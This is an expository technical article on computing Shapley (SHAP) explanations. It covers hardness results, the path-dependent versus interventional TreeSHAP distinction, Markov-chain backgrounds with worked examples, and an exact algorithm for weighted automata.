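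A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. An example is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, for example counting the ways to divide the list into two groups with the same sum. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard or #P-hard problems.

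Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the Shapley values gives one for computing the model's average output, and vice versa. The first direction is easy, since subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average.

For the other direction, suppose that every feature is 0 or 1 and that the explained input is all ones. Let $g$ be a function of $n$ features, where feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $p_j$. Now choose a number $z>0$. Fix each feature at 1 with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise draw it as usual. Feature $j$ then equals 1 with the shifted probability

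$$p_j'=\frac{p_j+z}{1+z}.$$

The chance that the fixed features are exactly those in a given set of size $k$ is $z^k/(1+z)^n$. The average of $g$ under the shifted probabilities, $\mathbb E_z[g]$, is therefore a weighted average over all coalitions:

$$(1+z)^n\,\mathbb E_z[g]=\sum_{k=0}^n z^k v_k,\qquad v_k=\sum_{|S|=k}\mathbb E[g\mid X_S=1].$$

Computing the average for $n+1$ different values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine all the sums $v_k$. The Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size, so these sums are enough to compute Shapley values. We compute one feature's Shapley value by setting that feature to 1 and then to 0, and finding the sums for the two resulting functions of the other features.

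In this example, the model is the same as before, but the two features are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. Setting $x_1=1$ reduces the model to $g=x_2$, and setting $x_1=0$ reduces it to 0. For $g$, choosing $z=1$ shifts the probability that $x_2=1$ to 3/4 and gives $v_0+v_1=1.5$, while $z=2$ shifts it to 5/6 and gives $v_0+2v_1=2.5$. So $v_0=0.5$ and $v_1=1$. Because feature 1 already equals 1 half the time, adding it to a coalition raises the expected output by only half of $v_0$ or $v_1$, and $\phi_1=\tfrac12(\tfrac12\cdot0.5+\tfrac12\cdot1)=0.375$.

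The average output of a tree is easy to compute. Each case reaches one leaf, and if the features are independent, the probability of reaching a given leaf is a product of one probability for each feature on its path. The theorem therefore gives polynomial-time Shapley values for trees, and for forests and boosted trees, which sum the outputs of trees.

Logistic regression is a surprising exception. Its log odds are linear and easy to explain, but computing Shapley values for the probability it returns is #P-hard, even if every feature is an independent fair coin flip. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this by giving the model very large weights based on a list of whole numbers. Each input then selects some of the numbers, and the model returns almost 1 if they add up to more than half the total and almost 0 otherwise. For the list 1, 2, 3, three of the eight selections exceed half the total,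 so the average output is about 3/8. If the list couldn't be divided equally, four selections would exceed half, because whenever a selection is above half, the numbers left out are below half. Only three do, so there must be one equal division, into $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. An algorithm that computes the average could therefore count equal divisions.

### The claim in the 2018 paper

Lundberg and colleagues kept the observational definition from 2017 and presented path-dependent TreeSHAP as a way to compute the resulting Shapley values exactly for trees in polynomial time. In the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a user reported a model and dataset where swapping the two features left both unchanged, but TreeSHAP gave the features unequal values.

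Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six rows: two each of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and one each of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The tree splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$. Three rows have $x_2=0$, and two of them have $x_1=0$, so

$$\mathbb E[f\mid X_2=0]=\tfrac23f(0,0)+\tfrac13f(1,0).$$

The path-dependent method instead gives each output weight 1/2, because half of the six rows have $x_1=0$. It doesn't update the weights at the top split once $x_2$ is known.

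Only the version of TreeSHAP that uses background rows computes the interventional expectation. In the opening example, the path-dependent $v(\{1\})$ is 0.9, while the interventional expectation is 0.5. A commenter in the discussion concluded that TreeSHAP computes the interventional expectation, without distinguishing the two versions, and *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) cites work for the same claim.

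The original algorithm probably can't be corrected and stay fast. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing observational Shapley values is #P-hard when the rows of a dataset are the distribution, even for a model that returns the value of one feature. Computing the average output takes only one pass over the rows, but the Shapley values depend on which rows match the explained case on each possible set of features. The proof relates this to counting all the ways to pick a set of features and a group of rows that all match the explained case on those features. Storing the distribution as a tree doesn't help, because a tree about twice the size of the data can represent any such dataset.

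The result concerns how the amount of computation grows with the number of features, so it is no obstacle for data with as few features as the drug survey. It also doesn't settle the question for other kinds of dependence. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that the problem is already NP-hard for naive Bayes distributions, in which the features are independent once one of them is known. But Marzouk and de la Higuera found a polynomial-time algorithm for trees when the features form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each feature depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

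### Which version the software runs

By default, SHAP's tree explainer uses the interventional version if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent version otherwise. This setting, called "auto", arrived with version 0.47 in March 2025, according to the documentation and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Gnasso's statement in September 2026 that recent releases default to the interventional value function is therefore true only for users who supply a background dataset. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. The explainer can explain probabilities, rather than raw outputs such as log odds, only in the interventional version.

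The Python library shapiq also has a `TreeExplainer`, but its default is path-dependent, so the explainer's name doesn't identify the version either.

Two trees with the same outputs on the same data can have different path-dependent values, so neither the data nor the model's outputs fully determine the values. The labels can therefore mislead as well. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that predict what students know, describes the path-dependent version as roughly "true to the data" and the interventional version as "true to the model". Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the path-dependent value function as an empirical conditional expectation along the tree's splits.

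*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) presents a faster algorithm for path-dependent TreeSHAP in XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. The SHAP library calls XGBoost's code when it computes path-dependent values for XGBoost models. The remaining practical reason to use the path-dependent version is that it needs no data beyond the trained model, which helps when the training records are confidential.

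The interventional version removes the effect of split order between trees that compute the same function, but retraining can also change the function. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) addresses this by averaging interventional values over diverse models, using 100 background rows for each. The paper acknowledges that averaging doesn't remove the problem of off-distribution inputs.

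In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead keep the tree's splits fixed and ask how far a few extra training cases with unknown labels could move each Shapley value. For example, if 20 of the 60 cases in a leaf belong to the target class, one more case would put the leaf's output between 20/61 and 21/61. For a fixed tree and background, every Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so a range for the outputs gives a range for the value. This works for interventional values because the background is separate from the training counts. For path-dependent values, the extra cases would also change the branch weights. The method holds those weights fixed, so the range would miss part of the extra cases' effect.

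## A three-symbol sequence from a Markov chain

The algorithm that Marzouk and de la Higuera found for trees requires the features to form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends on the past only through the symbol just before it. Two things define a chain: the probabilities of the first symbol, and a transition matrix, which lists the probability of each possible next symbol after each current one. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of these numbers:

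$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}p(x_{i+1}\mid x_i).$$

Each of the three symbols is 0 or 1. The first is equally likely to be either, and each later symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The sequences 000 and 111 then each have probability $0.5\cdot0.9\cdot0.9=0.405$. The alternating sequences 010 and 101 each have probability $0.5\cdot0.1\cdot0.1=0.005$, and the other four have 0.045 each.

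The model returns 1 for the alternating sequences 010 and 101, and 0 for all others. The input to explain is 111, so its output is 0. The chain produces an alternating sequence 1% of the time, so the average output is 0.01 and the Shapley values must sum to 0 − 0.01 = −0.01.

### The eight coalitions

In the next table, a question mark stands for an absent symbol. In the first column of values, the symbols are independent fair coin flips, so the interventional and observational expectations agree. The other two columns use the chain.

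| Known symbols | Independent | Interventional, chain | Observational, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ??? | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1?? | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| ?1? | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| ??1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 11? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1?1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0122 |
| ?11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\phi_1$ | 0 | 0.02 | −0.0013 |
| $\phi_2$ | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.0074 |
| $\phi_3$ | 0 | 0.02 | −0.0013 |

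The two chain columns differ most when only the middle symbol is absent (1?1) and when only the middle symbol is known (?1?). For ?1?, the interventional method takes a row from the chain and overwrites its middle symbol with 1. The output is then 1 when both outer symbols are 0, which happens in the rows 000 and 010, so the average output is $0.405+0.005=0.41$. Nearly all of this comes from 000, a common sequence that the overwriting turns into 010. The observational method uses the probability that the chain puts a 0 on both sides of a 1, which is $0.1\cdot0.1=0.01$.

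Taking the outer symbols from whole rows of the chain makes this splice worse than drawing them separately. In 25% of cases, separate draws would both be 0, but the ends of a real row usually match, so both are 0 in 41% of rows.

With three features, the Shapley formula gives weight 1/3 to the marginal contribution when a feature comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 to each of the two cases in between. For the interventional values,

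$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(0.05-0.01)+\tfrac16(0-0.41)+\tfrac16(0.5-0.05)+\tfrac13(0-0)=0.02,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(0.41-0.01)+\tfrac16(0-0.05)+\tfrac16(0-0.05)+\tfrac13(0-0.5)=-0.05.$$

The third value equals the first because the problem looks the same from either end. For the observational values,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac16(0-0.01)+\tfrac16(0.0122-0.01)=-0.0013,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac26(0-0.01)+\tfrac13(0-0.0122)=-0.0074.$$

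Under the observational expectation, knowing one symbol does not change the probability that the sequence alternates, so a symbol gets no credit on its own. Knowing two equal neighbours rules alternation out, so all three symbols get negative values, and the middle symbol's value is the most negative because it has two neighbours. The interventional values of the outer symbols are positive, mainly because setting both ends to 1 turns half the background rows into 101. These positive values correctly describe how the detector responds to overwritten symbols, but they would puzzle someone who only sees sequences from the chain.

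The two methods differ by a larger factor as the chain becomes more regular. If each symbol differs from the one before it with probability $q$, the interventional value of the middle symbol is exactly $-q/2$, while its observational value is close to $-\tfrac23q^2$ for small $q$. The interventional value is about 7 times the observational value at $q=0.1$ and about 74 times at $q=0.01$.

### Filling a gap from both ends

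The observational column needed only one calculation of any difficulty, the middle symbol of 1?1. The same calculation works for a gap of any length. Suppose positions $i$ and $k$ are known, with values $a$ and $c$, and everything between them is absent. For a position $j$ in the gap, the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(x_j=b\mid x_i=a,x_k=c)=\frac{P(x_j=b\mid x_i=a)\,P(x_k=c\mid x_i=a,x_j=b)}{P(x_k=c\mid x_i=a)}.$$

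Once $x_j$ is known, the earlier symbol $x_i$ carries no further information about $x_k$. Dropping it leaves

$$P(x_j=b\mid x_i=a,x_k=c)=\frac{P(x_j=b\mid x_i=a)\,P(x_k=c\mid x_j=b)}{P(x_k=c\mid x_i=a)},$$

a product of two multi-step transition probabilities divided by a third.

Each multi-step probability comes from a short recursion. To reach $b$ in $m$ steps, the chain must be at some symbol $s$ after $m-1$ steps and then move from $s$ to $b$, so

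$$P(x_{i+m}=b\mid x_i=a)=\sum_s P(x_{i+m-1}=s\mid x_i=a)\,P(x_{i+m}=b\mid x_{i+m-1}=s).$$

In the example, two symbols $m$ steps apart are equal with probability $(1+0.8^m)/2$, which is 0.9 for neighbours and 0.82 for the two ends. The middle symbol of 1?1 is therefore 0 with probability $0.1\cdot0.1/0.82=0.0122$, as in the table. If the ends were 1 and 0 instead, the middle symbol would be 0 with probability $0.1\cdot0.9/0.18=0.5$.

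A symbol's probability depends only on the nearest known symbol on each side. Marzouk and de la Higuera illustrate this with the pattern a?a?b. The probability of the final b, given the two earlier a's, depends only on the a in position 3, because once that symbol is known, the one in position 1 adds no information. The missing fourth symbol depends only on positions 3 and 5. A gap at the start or end of the sequence has just one known neighbour, so the calculation is even simpler.

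To fill a longer gap, one can draw its symbols from left to right, applying the formula with $j=i+1$ each time and treating each new symbol as known. *A unified perspective on exponential tilt and bridge algorithms for rare trajectories* (2023) describes this procedure for sampling a "bridge", a Markov process with both ends fixed. The procedure multiplies the ordinary transition probability to each candidate symbol by the chance of reaching the far end from that symbol, then divides by the chance of reaching it from the current symbol.

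The symbols on both sides of a gap affect what is likely to fill it. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains predictions of patient survival from repeated measurements. It fills each missing time interval with a linear prediction from the interval before it, plus noise, but doesn't use the interval after it. Doing the same in the three-symbol example would give Shapley values of 0, −0.03 and 0.02, although the input, the chain and the model are all symmetric. Compared with interventional estimates on simulated patients, the method halved the error for one survival model, from 0.0064 to 0.0032, but doubled it for another, from 0.0135 to 0.0273. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that the second model may not have learned the linear correlations in the data.

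### What the assumption buys

Marzouk and de la Higuera chose Markov chains as a middle ground between independent features and models with hidden variables. In many sequences, the nearest symbols carry most of the information about a missing one, and a chain captures that with few parameters. A full distribution over DNA sequences of length 100 has $4^{100}-1$ free parameters, or about $10^{60}$. A chain with the same transition matrix at every position has 15, three for the first letter and twelve for the transitions. With a separate matrix at each position, as Marzouk and de la Higuera allow, it has 1,191.

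A single transition matrix also gives the exact conditional distribution for every coalition, whereas the estimators tried on the diabetes data had to approximate a different distribution for each one. Any error in the conditional distributions therefore comes from the chain itself.

Even with exact conditional probabilities, $v(S)$ can be slow to compute for some models. A gap of 30 binary symbols can be filled in about a billion ways, and an arbitrary model could return a different number for each. Summing over them is fast only if the model's structure fits the chain's, as a decision tree's does.

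Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use local dependence to save time in another way, by calculating a word's Shapley value from coalitions of nearby words only. With a window of $k$ words on each side, a text of $d$ words takes $2^{2k}d$ model runs instead of $2^d$. For 100 words and $k=2$, that is 1,600 runs. They prove that the average error is small if the word is almost independent of everything outside the window, given any subset of the window's other words, both with and without the model's output.

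A Markov chain doesn't guarantee this. Distant symbols are still correlated when the symbols between them are absent, and in the example the correlation is 0.11 at ten steps. A window that wide would take about a million model runs per symbol. The condition on the output also restricts the model, which may combine words from opposite ends of a text regardless of how the text was generated.

### Dependence over long distances

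Mutual information measures dependence as the number of bits of information that one symbol gives about another. In longer sequences from the same chain, neighbours share 0.53 bits, symbols ten steps apart share 0.008, and symbols fifty steps apart share less than a billionth of a bit. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prove that dependence in a Markov chain with finitely many symbols either decays exponentially, as it does here, or levels off at a constant in special cases such as a strictly repeating cycle. In English and French text, music by Bach and the human genome, they found that it falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the distance.

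The evidence for that power law in text is mixed. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reports that mutual information between characters falls exponentially, then nearly levels off after about ten characters. It argues that this mutual information is a poor measure, but agrees that long-range correlation exists. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) finds that a power law fits better than an exponential when the symbols are parts of speech. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) measured 0.1 to 0.5 bits of mutual information between bytes 512 positions apart in Wikipedia text. Their sequences were only 4,096 bytes long, and short samples inflate such estimates unless corrected, so the true figure could be much lower.

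A better test measures the information shared between whole blocks of text. In a Markov chain, the first half of a sequence affects the second half only through the symbol at the boundary, so in the example the halves share 0.53 bits however long they are. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to estimate this quantity for books and Wikipedia. The estimates kept growing as a power of the length over thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), which no chain with a short memory can reproduce.

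How much this matters depends on the data. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compared a predictor that uses only the previous byte with a neural network that reads a long context. On source code, the simple predictor needed 3.76 bits per byte and the network 1.54. On a bacterial genome, they needed 1.99 and 1.94. The small difference on the genome is weaker evidence for the simple predictor than it seems, because guessing at random among four letters takes 2 bits and neither predictor did much better.

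In an explanation, the values a Markov chain fills in may themselves be off-distribution. Lin and Tegmark mention a bracket that has to close after more than 100 characters. A chain whose state is a single character will fill a gap in a program without closing the program's brackets. If the model being explained checks for balanced brackets, the supposedly observational expectation then averages over programs with unbalanced brackets, much as it would with splicing.

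A chain has a longer memory if each symbol depends on the last $m$ symbols instead of one. It is still a Markov chain if each block of $m$ symbols is treated as a single state, so the gap formula carries over. Marzouk and de la Higuera say their algorithm extends to such chains when $m$ is small. But an alphabet of $k$ symbols has $k^m$ possible blocks. With four letters, a memory of 5 requires 3,072 free transition probabilities and a memory of 10 requires about 3.1 million. For a memory of 1,000, Lin and Tegmark put the number above $10^{602}$. Adding a hidden state to the chain requires fewer parameters, though they prove that dependence between the visible symbols still fades exponentially in the usual case.

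### Ordering the features

Sentences and heartbeat recordings have a natural order, but the features of a loan application don't. To use a Markov chain for a decision tree, someone has to choose an order for the features. The order age, income, accounts implies that age and the number of accounts are independent given income. The order income, age, accounts implies that income and the number of accounts are independent given age. These assumptions can give different Shapley values. Reversing a Markov chain gives another Markov chain, so ten features have $10!/2$, or about 1.8 million, essentially different orders.

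Some sets of features do not form a Markov chain in any order. If normally distributed features form a chain with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, features two steps apart have a correlation of $0.8^2=0.64$. In the earlier linear example, every pair had a correlation of 0.8, so no ordering of those features gives a Markov chain.

Even data with an obvious order in time may not form a first-order Markov chain. Halfway through a step, a walker's leg may be swinging forwards or backwards, and its position alone doesn't show which. The next position therefore depends on at least the last two positions, or on the current position and velocity.

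### Estimating the transition matrix

The probability of a transition from $a$ to $b$ is usually estimated as the fraction of observed transitions from $a$ that go to $b$. Small errors in this estimate can change the observational value a lot. With 100 observed transitions from a symbol, an estimated repeat probability of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03. If the true probability were 0.87, the observational value of the middle symbol would be −0.0129 instead of −0.0074, and if it were 0.93, the value would be −0.0035.

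Estimating a transition matrix takes far more data when there are many states. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* estimates one in which each state records which of a patient's measurements are missing at a given time. With ten measurements, there would be 1,024 possible states and more than a million possible transitions, most of which a hospital might never observe.

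Counting gives probability zero to transitions that never appear in the data. If the explained sequence contains one, some coalitions have no matching sequences to average over. Marzouk and de la Higuera avoid this by assuming that every probability is positive. In practice, an analyst can add a small number to every count, but the explanation of a rare sequence may then depend on the number chosen.

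In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) tested how much such errors matter for sequences of body movements, some of them simulated so that each moment depended on the one before. Because they knew the simulated distributions, they could compute the right answers. Filling gaps with a learned conditional distribution improved the explanations only when that distribution was accurate. Whether credit went to joints, time windows or combinations of the two mattered more than how the gaps were filled. Their value function runs the model once on an average fill rather than averaging its outputs over many fills, so the result applies only loosely to the expectations compared here.

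## Weighted automata: exact values under a Markov chain

A weighted automaton's structure fits a Markov chain's because the automaton computes its output by multiplying one matrix per symbol, much as the chain's probability for a sequence is a product of one number per step. At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Marzouk and de la Higuera presented a proof that an algorithm can compute a weighted automaton's observational Shapley values under a Markov chain exactly in polynomial time.

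### One matrix per symbol

A weighted automaton has a start vector $\alpha$, an end vector $\beta$ and a square matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$ in a finite alphabet. Its output for the sequence $w=w_1\dots w_n$ is

$$f(w)=\alpha^\top A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}\beta.$$

The number of rows in each matrix is the automaton's number of states. The following two-state automaton counts the 1s in a binary sequence:

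$$\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \beta=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $A_0$ changes nothing, while each $A_1$ adds 1 to the top right entry, which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ select. For the sequence 110, that entry is 2. The detector of alternating sequences in the last section also needs only two states, one for each symbol that could come next.

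Many familiar models have this form. A deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects each sequence, is a weighted automaton whose entries are all 0 or 1. In a hidden Markov model, each entry is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting a given symbol, and the output is the probability of the whole sequence. (Here the hidden Markov model is the model to explain, and the background is still an ordinary Markov chain.)

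Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020) proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that weighted automata are also equivalent to second-order recurrent neural networks with linear activations. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector at each step. In a second-order network with linear activations, each update multiplies the old vector by the new input and applies no further transformation.

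Most recurrent networks are non-linear, so an automaton can only approximate them. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025), which extends exact computation to other value functions and backgrounds, cites several proposals to use weighted automata as more transparent stand-ins for neural networks. If an automaton's output is within $\epsilon$ of the network's for every sequence, each coalition's value is within $\epsilon$ too, and each Shapley value is within $2\epsilon$. Without such a bound, the automaton's exact Shapley values may be far from the network's.

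For transformers, the architecture behind large language models, the idea is still theoretical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the attention step of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network. It then fits an automaton to a table of the network's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a sequence and a column for every possible ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two-token beginnings alone require 2.5 billion rows. The recurrent network must also be given the last token before it processes the sequence, because attention compares every earlier token with the last one. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real transformer.

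Li and colleagues give an example of a simple function that no weighted automaton can compute for sequences of every length. It returns 1 for any run of a's followed by equally many b's, and 0 for everything else. For a single fixed length, every function has a weighted automaton that computes it, but that automaton may need exponentially many states.

### Grouping coalitions by size

Marzouk and de la Higuera write a coalition as a pattern, which is the explained sequence with a hole in place of each symbol outside the coalition. For the input 110, the coalition of the first and third symbols is written 1?0. The value $v(p)$ of a pattern $p$ is the automaton's average output over the sequences that match it.

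Suppose that adding symbol $i$ to a coalition brings the number of known symbols to $m$. The Shapley formula gives that step the weight

$$\frac{(m-1)!\,(n-m)!}{n!}=\frac1m\cdot\frac{1}{\binom nm}.$$

There are $\binom nm$ patterns with $m$ known symbols, so $1/\binom nm$ is the chance of drawing any particular one of them at random. Write $\mathbb E_m$ for the average over all these patterns, and $p^{-i}$ for the pattern $p$ with a hole at position $i$. Then

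$$\phi_i=\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac1m\Bigl(\mathbb E_m[v(p)]-\mathbb E_m[v(p^{-i})]\Bigr).$$

Patterns that already have a hole at position $i$ cancel out of the difference. The algorithm therefore needs only $2n$ averages to explain one symbol, though each may cover an enormous number of patterns.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of holes instead of the number of known symbols, and it leaves out the pattern with no holes. For a sequence of one symbol, the printed sum has no terms. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, because the algorithm can compute the average for any number of holes.

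### Combining automata

Each average contains two sums, one over patterns and one over the sequences $x$ that could fill them:

$$\mathbb E_m[v(p)]=\sum_p U_m(p)\sum_x f(x)\,P(x\mid p).$$

Here $U_m(p)$ is $1/\binom nm$ if $p$ is a pattern of the input with $m$ known symbols, and 0 otherwise. Marzouk and de la Higuera represent each factor by an automaton and compute both sums with matrices.

Summation is the simplest operation. An automaton's total output over all sequences of length $n$ is

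$$\alpha^\top\Bigl(\sum_\sigma A_\sigma\Bigr)^{n}\beta,$$

because expanding the power gives one matrix product for every sequence. For the counter,

$$(A_0+A_1)^3=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^3=\begin{pmatrix}8&12\\0&8\end{pmatrix},$$

and the top right entry is 12, the total number of 1s in the eight binary sequences of length three.

A second operation, the product, multiplies the outputs of two automata on the same sequence. Each state of the product automaton is a pair of states, one from each original automaton, so the numbers of states multiply. The new automaton's matrices are the Kronecker products $A_\sigma\otimes B_\sigma$, formed by replacing each entry $a$ of $A_\sigma$ with the block $aB_\sigma$.

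The conditional probability $P(x\mid p)$ depends on both the sequence $x$ and the pattern $p$, so we represent it with a transducer, an automaton that reads two sequences of equal length side by side. The transducer has a matrix $G_\sigma^s$ for each pair of a sequence symbol $\sigma$ and a pattern symbol $s$, where $s$ may be a hole. Projection combines an automaton with matrices $A_\sigma$ and a transducer, and sums over every possible $x$. The result is an automaton that reads only patterns, with matrix $\sum_\sigma A_\sigma\otimes G_\sigma^s$ for each $s$.

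For the weights $U_m$, Marzouk and de la Higuera build an automaton that reads a pattern from left to right while tracking its position and the number of holes so far. It returns $1/\binom nm$ if the known symbols match the input and the final count is $n-m$. The whole calculation then takes three steps:

1. Project $f$ through the transducer for $P(x\mid p)$. The resulting automaton returns $v(p)$ for any pattern.
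2. Multiply it by the automaton for $U_m$.
3. Sum over all patterns of length $n$.

Repeating these steps with a transducer that treats position $i$ as a hole gives the average of $v(p^{-i})$.

### Dividing by the probability of a pattern

The transducer for $P(x\mid p)$ comes from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(x\mid p)=\frac{P(x)\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ matches }p\}}{P(p)}.$$

The numerator is easy to compute. An automaton can compute $P(x)$ by tracking the position and the previous symbol, and a single-state transducer can check whether $x$ and $p$ match, one pair of symbols at a time.

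The division is harder, because the reciprocal of an automaton's output is not always the output of another automaton. For example, the counter returns $n$ for a run of $n$ 1s, but no weighted automaton returns $1/n$ for every such run. This is because an automaton's outputs on runs of one symbol, taken in order of length, always satisfy a linear recurrence with constant coefficients, and the sequence $1/n$ doesn't satisfy any.

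For a general distribution, the probability of the next known symbol may depend on every earlier known symbol. An automaton that recorded them all could need exponentially many states. In a Markov chain, only the nearest earlier known symbol matters. If the known positions are $k_1<\dots<k_m$, then

$$P(p)=P(x_{k_1}=w_{k_1})\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}P\bigl(x_{k_{j+1}}=w_{k_{j+1}}\mid x_{k_j}=w_{k_j}\bigr).$$

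The reciprocal of this product is the product of its factors' reciprocals, which an automaton can multiply one by one as it reads the pattern. It has to track only the current position, the last known symbol and that symbol's position. A hole contributes a factor of 1. The conditional probabilities come from the multi-step recursion in the last section.

This step is best implemented from the paper's list of transitions, because the separate formula for updating the position of the last known symbol contains a misprint. The formula gives the wrong position whenever there is a hole between two known symbols.

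### Explaining a count

This example uses the counter, the input 110 and the chain from the last section, in which the first symbol is a fair coin flip and each later symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The next table gives the probability of each pattern, factored as above, and the average number of 1s in the sequences that match it.

| Pattern | $P(p)$ | $v(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
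| ??? | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1?? | 0.5 | 2.72 |
| ?1? | 0.5 | 2.80 |
| ??0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 11? | 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 | 2.90 |
| 1?0 | 0.5 · 0.18 = 0.09 | 1.50 |
| ?10 | 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 | 1.90 |
| 110 | 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.045 | 2.00 |

The two sequences that match 1?0 are 100, which has one 1, and 110, which has two. Each has probability 0.045. Projection adds up $1\cdot0.045+2\cdot0.045=0.135$, and dividing by their total probability, 0.09, gives 1.5.

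Averaging over patterns with the same number of known symbols gives:

| Known symbols $m$ | $\mathbb E_m[v(p)]$ | Hole at 1 | Hole at 2 | Hole at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.933 | 1.527 | 1.500 | 2.340 |
| 2 | 2.100 | 1.660 | 1.500 | 2.807 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.900 | 1.500 | 2.900 |

For the last symbol,

$$\phi_3=(1.933-2.340)+\tfrac12(2.100-2.807)+\tfrac13(2.000-2.900)=-1.06.$$

The other two Shapley values are 0.66 and 0.90. The three values sum to 0.5, which is the count of 2 minus the average count of 1.5. With the paper's printed weights, the values would be 0.64, 0.82 and −0.91, which sum to 0.55.

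The interventional values are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, because the count is a linear function of the symbols. The observational values are all larger in magnitude, because knowing one symbol also changes the expected values of the others. For example, the final 0 makes the two symbols before it more likely to be 0. The middle symbol has a larger value than the first because it has two neighbours.

### How much work polynomial time can hide

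The three-symbol example has only eight patterns, so listing them is easier than building automata. For 100 symbols there are $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$. The algorithm never lists them, but its automata can still be enormous. Suppose the model has two states, the alphabet has four letters, and the algorithm explains the 50th of 100 symbols using patterns with 50 holes. Multiplying the sizes of all the component automata gives more than ten trillion states.

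Most of those states are useless, because several components track the same position and always record the same value for it. Marzouk and de la Higuera say their proof can readily be converted into a practical algorithm, but the paper has no experiments or running times, so a programmer would have to work out how to eliminate the useless states.

One large saving comes from a property of Markov chains: once the known symbols are fixed, the contents of different gaps are independent of one another. The average of a matrix product is then the product of the averages for each gap. For positions $j<k$ that are both known, with only holes between them, let

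$$M_{jk}=\mathbb E\bigl[A_{X_{j+1}}\cdots A_{X_k}\mid X_j=w_j,\;X_k=w_k\bigr].$$

For 1?0, the missing symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $M_{13}$ is the average of $A_0A_0$ and $A_1A_0$. Its top right entry is 0.5. Multiplying by $A_1$ for the first symbol raises this to 1.5, as in the table.

This allows a short recursion over known positions. Let $F_m(k)$ be the sum of the partial products for all patterns whose $m$th known symbol is at position $k$. Then

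$$F_m(k)=\sum_{j<k}F_{m-1}(j)\,M_{jk},$$

where the recursion starts from $\alpha^\top$ at position 0, before the first symbol. A matching recursion from the right-hand end covers the rest of each pattern. Joining the two at position $i$ gives the total value of all patterns of each size in which symbol $i$ is known, and subtracting that from the total for all patterns of the same size gives the rest. For 100 symbols and a two-state automaton, both recursions together take about 340,000 multiplications of a two-entry vector by a $2\times2$ matrix, once the matrices $M_{jk}$ are known. An ordinary laptop can do that in seconds.

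### Reading a decision tree as a sequence

The theorem also covers decision trees, by way of logical formulas. Consider a formula made of clauses joined by "or", where each clause is a list of conditions joined by "and". The formula is disjoint if no input can satisfy two of its clauses. Marzouk and de la Higuera give this example with four binary features:

$$(x_1\wedge x_3\wedge x_4)\;\vee\;(\bar x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3)\;\vee\;(x_2\wedge\bar x_3).$$

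The symbols $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean "and" and "or", and a bar means "not". If we read the features in order as a sequence of four symbols, the clauses become the patterns 1?11, 011? and ?10?. An automaton with at most five states can check each pattern. We combine the three automata by placing their matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere. The resulting automaton returns the sum of their outputs, which is 1 if the input satisfies a clause and 0 otherwise.

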